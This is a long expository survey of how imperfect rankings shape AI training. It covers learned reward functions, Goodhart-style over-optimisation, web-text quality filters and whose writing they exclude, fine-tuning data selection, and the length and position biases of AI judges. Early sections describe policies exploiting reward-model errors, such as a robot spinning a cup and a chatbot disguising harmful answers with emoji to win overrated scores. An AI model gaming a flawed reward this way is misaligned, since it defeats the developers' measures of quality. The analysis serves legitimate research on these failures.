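Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the training data contain 1,000 moments, of which five show a robot spinning a cup. The learned reward function is perfect except that it gives those five moments a reward of 1 instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.005, but a robot that constantly spins the cup earns the highest possible learned reward and a true reward of 0.

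A small average error also implies a small loss on comparisons, so the argument extends to functions fitted to rankings. The problem arises because training a policy changes how common each behaviour is. Spinning went from 0.5 percent of the data to everything the trained policy does.

#### When the data are good enough

There is a reassuring result for datasets that cover every action in every situation. If the learned reward is accurate enough, the policy's regret must be small. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a sufficient condition for keeping regret below a limit L:

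ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (share of the rarest state-action pair) × L

Here ε is the average error as a share of the reward's range, and γ is the discount factor. The first two factors multiply to at most about 0.7. If the rarest action in some situation makes up one millionth of the data and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. Few real tasks could meet this condition, and the team proves that nobody can loosen it by more than a factor of √2.

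For some tasks, no dataset is good enough for a low test error to rule out a bad policy. Suppose the acceptable error is 1 percent and there are 100 bad policies whose behaviours do not overlap. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100 percent, so at least one has a share of 1 percent or less, and the reward model could misjudge it and stay within the acceptable error. Language models may have this problem because they can phrase a harmful answer in countless ways. In Fluri's example, a chatbot replaces every space in a harmful answer with a cat emoji. The reward model has probably seen almost no answers like that, so it could overrate them without visibly raising the test error.

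#### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

Fluri and colleagues prove that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not remove the problem if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. The penalty is meant to make very unusual answers less likely, but by the formula given earlier, with a penalty strength of 0.1, an answer that starts with a one-in-a-million chance reaches roughly even odds if the reward model scores it 1.4 higher than the alternatives.

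In their robot tasks, Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from the training data, and performance got even worse. The penalty relied on a second learned model, which gave the policy another function to exploit. They suspect other versions of the penalty could still work.

The worst-case proof shows that a harmful reward function can fit the data, but not that ordinary training is likely to find one. Neural networks usually generalise from nearby examples instead of assigning arbitrary rewards to rare behaviour. Fluri therefore calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. Ordinary training does sometimes find harmful reward functions, as it did with the spinning arm and the spoon behind the head. It often avoids them, though. In Breakout and Space Invaders, for example, T-REX learned rewards that remained accurate for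 play much better than the demonstrations.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge for the same reason. Suppose 1 percent of comparisons involve a robot that stalls, and the judge gets all of those wrong and the rest right. Its pairwise accuracy is 99 percent, yet a policy could learn to stall all the time. If the same judge also labels the test pairs, the reward function's measured accuracy may not fall.

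### Over-optimisation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies when a flawed reward function goes from useful to harmful. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, as a policy improves on a flawed reward, the true return may rise at first and then fall as training continues.

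Mia's ranking of the pouring runs illustrates the cause. Her reward adds 1 × speed, whereas the designers subtract it. Going from a half-cup (0.5, 0.3) to a full pour at the same speed (0.9, 0.3) raises her reward from 2.3 to 3.9 and the true return from 1.7 to 3.3. The cup is then as full as the robot can make it, so the robot can only increase her reward by pouring faster. At a speed of 1.0, her reward rises to 4.6, but the true return drops to 2.6.

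Karwowski and colleagues explain the general case similarly. Early in training, the policy can usually improve on both the flawed reward and the true one. When it reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to change direction to keep increasing the flawed reward, and the new direction may lower the true return. This is more likely when the two rewards are further apart and when optimisation is stronger.

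The team tested this in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. For each one, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to create increasingly inaccurate versions. They then optimised policies on these versions with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. That figure counts every drop, however small, and the researchers made the inaccurate rewards by mixing, not by fitting functions to rankings. It shows that the pattern is common, but it does not estimate how often a ranking error will cause it.

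Karwowski and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall in language models. Gao and colleagues trained reward models using a "gold standard" reward function, then optimised language models against them. Performance under the gold standard improved at first and later declined. The effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data. The same standard supplied the training signal and measured the result, so imperfect learning was enough to cause the decline, even without a judge with the wrong aims.

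Random label errors may matter less in language models than in the robot experiments because language model developers often have far more comparisons. In the scaling experiment described earlier, reward learning tolerated heavy noise with 300,000 labels, while the *B-Pref* tests used no more than 20,000. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the final answers, and it does not apply to systematic errors.

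## Filtering web text for language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it from web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds far more text than most developers can afford to train on, and much of it is spam, menus and product lists. Developers therefore rank the pages and keep the highest-ranked ones. They don't fit a reward function at this stage, so the ranking affects the model only by determining which pages it is trained on.

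A policy can learn to do whatever a flawed reward overrates, as the spinning robot arm did, but a filter can only choose among pages that already exist, so its errors do different damage. A few misranked pages among billions hardly matter. Ranking a whole kind of text too low does more harm, because the model may then train on almost none of it.

### How a quality filter works

A typical filter takes four steps:

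1. Choose reference texts that stand for good writing, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. Train a classifier to tell the reference texts from random web pages.
3. Score every page in the pool by the classifier's estimate of the chance that it is a reference text.
4. Keep the top-scoring share, such as 10 percent.

Whoever chooses the reference texts in effect ranks the pages in the pool, because that choice largely determines their order without anyone comparing the pages with one another.

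The score measures how much a page resembles the reference texts, which is not the same as quality. Suppose the classifier learns from equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, and that one kind of text makes up a share r of the reference texts and a share w of the web pages. If the classifier recognises the kind but nothing else about a page, its best estimate is:

score = r / (r + w)

The filter is trained with reference texts as good examples and random web pages as bad ones, even though many of the random pages are good. If question-and-answer pages make up 50 percent of the reference texts and 2 percent of the web, they score 96 percent. News scores 1 percent, however well written it is, if it makes up 0.1 percent of the reference texts and 10 percent of the web.

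### Choosing the reference texts

The main controlled test of reference texts comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a benchmark in which researchers change the training text but keep the model's design, the training settings and the amount of text fixed. In this test, each model had about 7 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The pool was much larger than that, so models trained on the same amount of text whether or not it was filtered. The robot experiments needed size-matched random subsets to keep the amounts equal.

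The team trained each classifier on 200,000 reference texts and 200,000 random web pages that had already passed simple rules against spam and duplicates. They used fastText, a fast program that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The main score is an average over 22 tests of language understanding and knowledge, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

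| Reference texts | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions with answers, plus Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions with answers, plus Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
| GPT-3-style mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |
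| No classifier | – | 38.3 |

Using any of the three conventional reference sets gave worse results than using no classifier. Li and colleagues could not repeat most of their training runs, so the gap between 37.5 and 38.3 may be chance, but the gap for Wikipedia is harder to dismiss as chance. They also tried adding supposedly good sources (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code) directly to the training text. This lowered a smaller model's score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the sources were mixed into their best filtered text, but it improved models trained on less carefully filtered text.

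Wikipedia can be a useful reference. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a fastText classifier on Wikipedia and books, and training on the text it selected raised their models' average score from 5.8 to 7.1. Their models were smaller, and they trained on a few billion tokens from a different collection. The value of a reference set probably depends on what the pool already contains and what the tests measure.

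#### Reddit votes as a source of reference texts

Reddit votes helped to choose two of these reference sets. The collection of linked pages was built like the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three up-votes. These votes select for what Reddit's users like to share. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1 percent of the websites in an open copy of that data supplied 75 percent of the documents. The most common sources were large British and American news outlets.

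The more successful reference set used votes on answers rather than on links. Half of it came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit community that answers questions in simple terms. Li and colleagues took the top-scoring answer to each question if it had at least five points and the page had at least three comments. If two answers tied, they took the longer one, which biases the set slightly towards longer answers.

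These votes have the herding and timing problems of any forum, but the resulting ranking errors probably matter less here than in a reward model. If an early vote lifts the second-best explanation above the best one, the classifier still learns from an explanation in plain language. The comparison did not include randomly chosen answers, so the gain may have come mainly from the question-and-answer format rather than the votes.

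The team tested another measure of popularity, PageRank, which scores a website by the links that lead to it. They ranked pages by this score and split them into five equal groups. A model trained on any one group did worse than a model trained on a random sample of all five.

### The human study

Li and colleagues also tested whether the filters that agree best with people produce the best models. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged whether 499 random pages would make good training text. Three of them judged each page, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 281 pages, so two readers of the same page agreed about 71 percent of the time.

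The team compared these labels with each filter's scores using ROC-AUC, the same measure as Bedi's detection figures for robot runs. In this case, ROC-AUC is the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50 percent. For each filter, the team then trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on roughly the top 15 percent of pages.

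AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a page is suitable for training, agreed best with the readers. Its ROC-AUC was about 82 percent, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31, and the best and worst fastText filters both had a ROC-AUC of about 73 percent. Agreement with people therefore did not predict which filter would produce a better model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain AskLLM's lead in agreement, because with 499 pages the standard error of each ROC-AUC is only about 2 points.

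Part of that lead may come from shared instructions. Under the AskLLM prompt, pages were judged on whether they offered useful facts, taught tasks such as writing letters, poems and emails, and were free of harmful content. The human readers received a very similar checklist, so the two may have agreed because they applied the same criteria, which turned out to be a poor guide.

The readers also judged pages one at a time, whereas a model learns from the whole collection. Their instructions gave a noodle recipe as an example of a good page. A model may benefit from many recipes, but the millionth adds little, and a reader who sees only one page cannot tell how many recipes the collection already has. Li and colleagues suspect that human selections lack variety, but they did not test this.

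#### The benchmark as another judge

Calling the readers wrong assumes that the benchmark is right, but the team chose its 22 tests partly because they give stable results with small models. Many of the tests consist of short questions, and the winning reference set consists of questions and instructions with answers, so some of its advantage may come from teaching the model the format of the tests.

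Leaked test questions probably do not explain the gains, because scores on two of the best-known tests did not fall when the team removed text that overlapped with them. The ranking of the data sets also stayed largely the same across model sizes and training settings, though a consistent ranking could still contain a systematic error. The models did less well on code and mathematics, and the team lists fairness, safety and other languages as areas that the benchmark should cover better.

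Results varied even among question-answering tests. Filters that agreed more with the readers did slightly better on StrategyQA and slightly worse on SQuAD, though both relationships were weak.

In one respect, the readers did fail at the task they were given. The team had shown them the list of tests and encouraged them to review it before judging how useful each page would be. In Coyne's terms, their labels were evidence about a fact, namely which pages would improve the model's results. The labels were poor evidence of that, even if the tests are also a poor definition of good text.

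### Comparing pages with an AI judge

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, replaced the reference texts with an AI judge. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo pairs of excerpts and asked which had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise to understand. The judge compared 250,000 pairs on each criterion. They presented each pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour the excerpt in one position.

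Comparisons worked better than ratings in a small trial. The researchers ranked ten documents by writing style, then asked GPT-3.5 to do the same. Its pairwise choices matched their ranking more closely (Kendall's tau of 0.79) than its ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 did (0.61).

The team used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a smaller model that scores each page on each criterion, because asking GPT-3.5 about every page in a 260-billion-token collection would have cost too much.

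The team tried two ways of selecting 30 billion tokens. One kept only the top-rated pages. The other drew pages at random, with the chance of drawing a page with score s proportional to:

exp(s / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly a page's score affects its chance of being drawn. The team scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and got its best results with τ = 2. At that setting, a page that scores one standard deviation higher than another is e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as likely to be drawn, so poorly rated pages can still be selected. The table shows average results on ten tests for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The average with random selection was 44.9.

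| Criterion | Top-rated pages only | Weighted sampling, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |

Educational value was the most useful criterion. Selecting pages by it with weighted sampling improved scores on all ten tests, and the model did about as well as one trained on 50 percent more randomly selected text. Writing style barely helped, although it may be the closest of the four criteria to what people usually mean by good writing. Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia or books gave scores of 42.9 and 43.8, below random selection, as in most of the DCLM comparisons.

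Keeping only the top-rated pages made results on at least one test worse than random selection did, whichever criterion was used, though the averages partly obscure this. The models also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 9.0 to between 10.5 and 11.5, whereas weighted sampling lowered it slightly. Keeping only the pages rated as requiring the most expertise reduced the average score on three common-sense tests from 55.0 to 48.7. Sampling pages that ranked low on expertise, or low on facts, improved all three scores, so the right rank for a page can depend on the purpose.

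Some of the judge's errors were systematic. Some pages ranked high for educational value because they were about schools or universities, even though they taught nothing. English text also scored higher, although the judge had instructions to ignore the language. GPT-3.5 had agreed with the researchers on at least 92 percent of test pairs for every criterion, but the researchers had chosen pairs with clear differences, which are the least likely to reveal these errors.

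#### Edu-QuRating

By 2026, some developers were filtering text that had already passed an educational filter. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) started from a version of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, and replaced the single criterion of educational value with six. Three concern the level of the material, and the other three are factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure (how clearly a page orders and explains its content).

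GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of excerpts, and a smaller model learned to reproduce its choices. The smaller model matched GPT-4.1 mini on 91.7 percent of new pairs. This figure measures agreement, so it would stay high even if GPT-4.1 mini often treated confident errors as facts. Some materials for preschool children scored low on accuracy, and Garrod and colleagues suggest this may be because they contain fairy tales.

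The team scored 322 million pages and kept the 16 percent that were above the median on accuracy, engagement and structure. It then trained small models on mixtures of 70 percent web text and 30 percent mathematics and code.

| Web text | Average accuracy on nine tests |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.1% |
| Above the median on all three criteria | 39.0% |
| Stricter on structure, looser on accuracy and engagement | 39.6% |
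| Half stricter selection, half DCLM text | 39.6% |

The team made the stricter selection by accident when it set the wrong cutoffs in an earlier run. The resulting model did better than the one with the intended cutoffs. This is weak evidence that structure matters more than accuracy, because each row reports a single training run. Scores rose mostly on tests of school science and everyday common sense, and hardly changed on tests of broad academic knowledge. The filtered pages also came from a version of FineWeb-Edu with more duplicates removed, which may explain part of the gains.

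Garrod and colleagues then used the same scores as a reward for training a model to write educational answers. Training with both this reward and one for the structure of the answer produced answers that an AI judge preferred to the original model's. This again risks over-optimisation, because a reward that overrates cheerful, well-organised mistakes encourages the model to write them.

### Whose text ranks low

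A filter that improves a model's average test scores may still remove some people's writing more often than others'. Gururangan and colleagues studied this with 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as reference texts. They then related each school's average filter score to the school's size and type and to census data on the surrounding area.

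Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, each of the following went with an increase of about 1 percentage point in the average score:

- a 14-point increase in the percentage of people living in urban areas
- a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a fourfold increase in the number of students

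Each of these effects is modest, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. But the effects can add up. For two schools of the same size and type, the fitted difference is about 11 points if one is in an entirely rural area where 20 percent of adults have degrees and the other is in an entirely urban area where 60 percent do and homes cost four times as much.

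An article's topic mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronoun use. Doubling a piece's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Some of the difference between schools may therefore come from what their students write about.

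The scores also had little to do with other standards of quality. News from factually unreliable outlets scored about the same as news from reliable ones. For essays in an English exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

#### Website authors

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the writers' interests, occupations and locations from that page, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most filters, they examined which sites would remain if the filter kept only the top 10 percent of pages, and which would disappear if it removed the bottom 10 percent. A filter whose scores were unrelated to who wrote a page would keep or remove about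 10 percent of every group. The table shows the groups furthest from that figure.

| Reference texts | Topic kept most | Occupation or role kept most | Occupation or role removed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-style mix | News and media, 27% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media, 28% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
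| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

Pages by the groups that did well resemble the reference texts, as expected from the formula for the classifier's score. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations ranked slightly lower, but ranking had no significant link with the wealth of the author's country. Contrary to Lucy and colleagues' expectations, the filters generally ranked individuals' pages above organisations' pages, which tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

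The clearest regional differences came from programs that check whether a page is in English. One of them removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed languages, and others were in English but full of names the programs did not recognise.

A strict cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in how many pages are kept. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one group's pages score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. A filter that keeps the top half of the other pages keeps 38 percent of the group's. A filter that keeps the top 10 percent of the other pages keeps only 5.7 percent of the group's, little more than half the rate for the others. Weighted sampling with τ = 2 and the same overall share would reduce this gap, keeping about 9 percent of the group's pages.

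The QuRating results fit this pattern. Wettig and colleagues used weighted sampling to select 10 percent of the *AboutMe* pages. Ranking by required expertise kept 22 percent of pages by postdoctoral fellows but only 6 percent of those by people who called themselves mommies, crafters or quilters. Keeping only the top-rated pages made the differences far larger.

None of these studies of authorship trained a language model on the filtered text, so they do not show how much worse a model serves people whose writing appears less often in its training data. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some authors may be glad to be left out.

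### News, code and current data sets

The switch to question-and-answer reference texts may have reversed the older filters' preference for news. Seo and colleagues built a classifier using the DCLM recipe and inspected the pages with the most extreme scores. Many pages that scored 0 percent were well-formed texts that resembled news, including a readable article about companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some pages that scored 100 percent were nonsense.

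Seo and colleagues attribute the low scores to news being common on the web but rare among instructions and explanations, which matches the formula given earlier. They suggest that the nonsense scored well because it looked like the code and mathematics in the instruction data. Both explanations are untested. The researchers inspected extreme cases and did not measure how often news ranks low, and they were arguing for a rival filter. Still, any article that scores 0 percent will fail a 10 percent cutoff.

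*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the DCLM filter as widely used on Common Crawl. The filter produced a public data set of 3.8 trillion tokens, and Li and colleagues list two later open projects, Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2, among those that built on their benchmark or methods. The other common approach is to have a language model label good pages and then train a classifier on those labels. FineWeb-Edu, a data set of 1.3 trillion tokens made this way, selects pages only for educational value. Li and colleagues trained matching models on about 280 billion tokens of each data set and got benchmark scores of 48.9 with DCLM and 41.9 with FineWeb-Edu.

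Ma and colleagues argue that the DCLM filter discards too much text related to programming. They compared it with a method that ignores quality and selects pages that differ as much as possible from those already chosen. Both methods started from the same set of web pages and kept 40 percent of it. The code column shows prediction error in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Selection | Error on code | Accuracy on seven general tests |
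|---|---|---|
| DCLM filter | 2.67 | 50.2% |
| Varied pages | 2.56 | 48.9% |
| Random pages | 2.73 | 47.7% |

The filter was best on general tests but worse than the varied selection on code, and it stayed behind on code when the team added a large amount of programming text to both selections. Ma and colleagues call this a collapse in diversity. That seems too strong, because although the ranking discarded some useful pages, the filter still beat random selection on code.

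## Choosing example answers for fine-tuning

A language model trained only on web text can continue a page, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets a prompt x and learns to reproduce a chosen answer y, one token at a time, by reducing this loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by raising the probability the model gives each token of the chosen answer. This is behaviour cloning with text instead of robot actions, and it uses no reward function. Suppose a user asks how long to soft-boil an egg, and the judge prefers a confident answer of 16 minutes over a plainer answer of six. A reward model would fit this comparison along with thousands of others, which could outweigh it. Fine-tuning on the chosen answer makes the model more likely to write "16" in reply to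 that question. The training set leaves out the rejected answer, so the model also cannot learn from the contrast between the two.

### LIMA, AlpaGasus and the longest answers

In 2023, many developers came to believe that a few excellent answers were better than many ordinary ones. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 answers. They took 400 from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from an existing dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. On Stack Exchange, they took the top-voted answer to a question if its score was at least 10. On Reddit, they chose by hand from the most popular posts, because witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes than helpful ones.

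Crowd workers generally preferred LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 answers written by an OpenAI model. To test their filters, Zhou and colleagues trained one smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's answers 0.5 points higher on a six-point scale. But the filters removed every answer under 1,200 characters as well as those with few votes, so some of the gain may have come from length.

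*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used an AI judge instead of people. ChatGPT scored each Alpaca answer for accuracy from 0 to 5, and the team kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained on all the answers and one trained on a random subset of the same size. In a small human study, the filtered model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 38.8 percent, compared with 36.9 for the random subset and 40.9 for the full dataset. The ranking was therefore useful, but it did not make up for the discarded answers on every test.

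A much simpler ranking, by answer length, then did about as well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and compared them with LIMA's 1,000 and with the 1,000 that scored highest under the AlpaGasus method. The table shows results on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval gives a percentage win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10.

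| Benchmark and starting model | Highest AI scores | LIMA | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B | 2.69 | 2.74 | 3.16 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama-2-13B | 4.87 | 5.64 | 4.80 |
| AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B | 4.91 | 6.76 | 7.13 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | 3.63 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B | 4.70 | 5.18 | 5.32 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 6.06 | 6.18 | 5.80 |

The longest answers ranked first in four of the six rows, though sometimes by very little. In direct comparisons between Llama-2-7B models, GPT-4 preferred the one trained on the longest answers 46.3 percent of the time and the one trained on LIMA 28.3 percent of the time.

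GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest answers a score of 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus cutoff, yet when GPT-4 judged the trained models, it preferred the ones trained on those answers. Either GPT-3.5's scores were a poor guide to which answers make good training examples, or GPT-4's preference reflected something other than quality, such as length.

Zhao and colleagues considered their evidence against a length bias conclusive. The model trained on the longest answers wrote replies about as long as the LIMA version's, so length alone does not explain why it won. Letting their best model write longer replies did not raise its win rate. When asked to ignore length, people also preferred the longest-answer model to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71 percent of 425 comparisons, but this study did not include LIMA or AlpaGasus. In another check, the team forced rival models to write at least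 150 tokens per reply, which may simply have made them ramble.

The LIMA version, however, scored highest on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with fixed answers. It averaged 55.9 percent, compared with about 54 percent for both the longest-answer and AlpaGasus versions. The best training set depended partly on how the trained models were evaluated. If the judge that selects the answers and the judge that evaluates the model both favour long, detailed replies, a ranking that favours length will look like an improvement.

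### Biases of AI judges in 2025 and 2026

#### Length

Recent tests have separated length from quality more carefully. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four AI judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74 percent of decided pairs, even though winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. When the team held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57 percent. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can include more of the article.

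Padding makes an answer longer without making it more informative, so it gives a cleaner test. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that padding can look either thorough or long-winded, so they tested it on both the better and the worse of two answers. A judge that favours padding makes mistakes when the worse answer is padded, and one that penalises padding makes them when the better answer is. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a Claude model slightly disfavoured expanded answers but nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

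Some newer reward models lean towards shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models chose the correct answer to a school mathematics problem. An older model, DeBERTa, was right 83.7 percent of the time when the correct answer was wordy, but only 49.5 percent when it was concise. The newer Skywork-Qwen-8B was right 71.0 percent of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 84.9 percent when it was concise. Developers who assume a newer model prefers long answers, and correct for that, could therefore make its errors worse.

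The size of the bias also depends on how researchers measure it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges. However, it used only one benchmark and one set of instructions, and it warns against generalising. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that also handle images and found that some strongly favoured wordier versions of the same answer.

#### Position

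An unbiased judge should choose the same answer whichever it reads first. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries and did not allow ties, the judges picked the same position both times in 24 to 53 percent of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues found that position bias had almost disappeared in their 2026 language models.

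A single model's position bias can vary greatly between studies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 pairs, and in 794 of these it both times picked whichever summary came second. In *Reliability without Validity*, the same model was one of three Anthropic judges whose position bias averaged only 0.020. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the large contrast suggests the bias depends on the task as well as the model.

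The harm from position bias depends on how developers order the answers. If they shuffle the order, the bias causes random errors, because an answer's position is unrelated to its features. If they always put the newer model's answer second, a judge that favours the second position will systematically favour the newer model.

#### Own style and tone

Evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* found that models tended to give their own answers higher scores, but Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference. Such bias is hard to establish because a strong model's own answers may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains. *Preference Leakage* (2025) warns that a judge may also favour a student model trained on the judge's answers. A developer who uses the same model to write the examples and evaluate the student could then mistake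 shared style for progress.

Cheaper judges may bring back older problems. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which cost far less than language-model judges and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

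### Checking the final answer

These biases seem avoidable in mathematics and programming. A developer can ask a strong model, called the teacher, for worked solutions and keep those whose final answer matches a known result or whose code passes a test. Length and tone don't affect this check, but it measures only the outcome.

Suppose a teacher answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It reasons soundly on 60 and gets 54 of those right, making a mistake at the last step on the other six. Its reasoning is faulty on the remaining 40, but it picks the right option by luck on a quarter of them. Checking only the final answers keeps 64 solutions, ten of which contain faulty reasoning, and discards six that were sound until the last step. This check can also favor solutions that work backwards from a known answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments in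 which reasoning written to justify a given answer harmed training even though the answer was correct.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking helps. In each experiment, they changed one step of the selection process and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 31,600 worked solutions. To compare filters fairly, they generated 63,200 solutions, applied a filter and drew 31,600 from those that remained. The table shows average accuracy for the models trained on mathematics problems.

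| Teacher and selection | Mathematics tests | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, random half | 64.8% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, passed a check by a GPT model | 61.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all 63,200 solutions | 65.6% | 41.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.6% | 44.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0% | 30.6% |

The checked solutions did worse than the random half, possibly because a teacher gets easy problems right more often, so the filter removes many hard ones. Other filters did slightly better on science and programming data, but none clearly beat using all the solutions. In a separate experiment with 16,000 programming examples, selecting solutions that passed AI-written tests gave 36.0 percent on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, versus 38.5 percent for a random sample.

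Checking solutions may be more useful for larger models. When Guha and colleagues retrained models on the unchecked version of an earlier dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 41.9 to 45.0, but a 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.5 to 62.1. With a single comparison at each size, this is only weak evidence that wrong solutions harm stronger models more.

#### The best-scoring teacher

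Ranking teachers by their own test scores also gave the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 23 percentage points on JEEBench (Indian entrance-exam problems) and by 8 points on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's solutions to either mathematics or programming problems had higher average scores. When Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 each rewrote the solutions in a small mathematics dataset, the student trained on Claude's solutions scored 87.0 percent on a standard mathematics test, and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's scored 95.4 percent.

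*Shape of Thought* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It found that solutions written by a model, even ones with wrong final answers, could train a weaker model better than solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to model-written text being closer to what the student would write itself. QwQ-32B belongs to the same Qwen family as the student in the *OpenThoughts* tests, which fits this explanation, but those tests did not compare teachers across different students.

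### Corrupting worked solutions

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged worked solutions to find out which parts matter. They started with 4,618 correct solutions from a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview. These are long texts in which the model tries an approach, finds problems and backtracks. Some versions changed the content, for example by replacing digits with random ones, while others changed the structure by shuffling steps, deleting them or replacing them with steps from other solutions. The researchers also collected an equal number of solutions with wrong final answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests.

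| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half the digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
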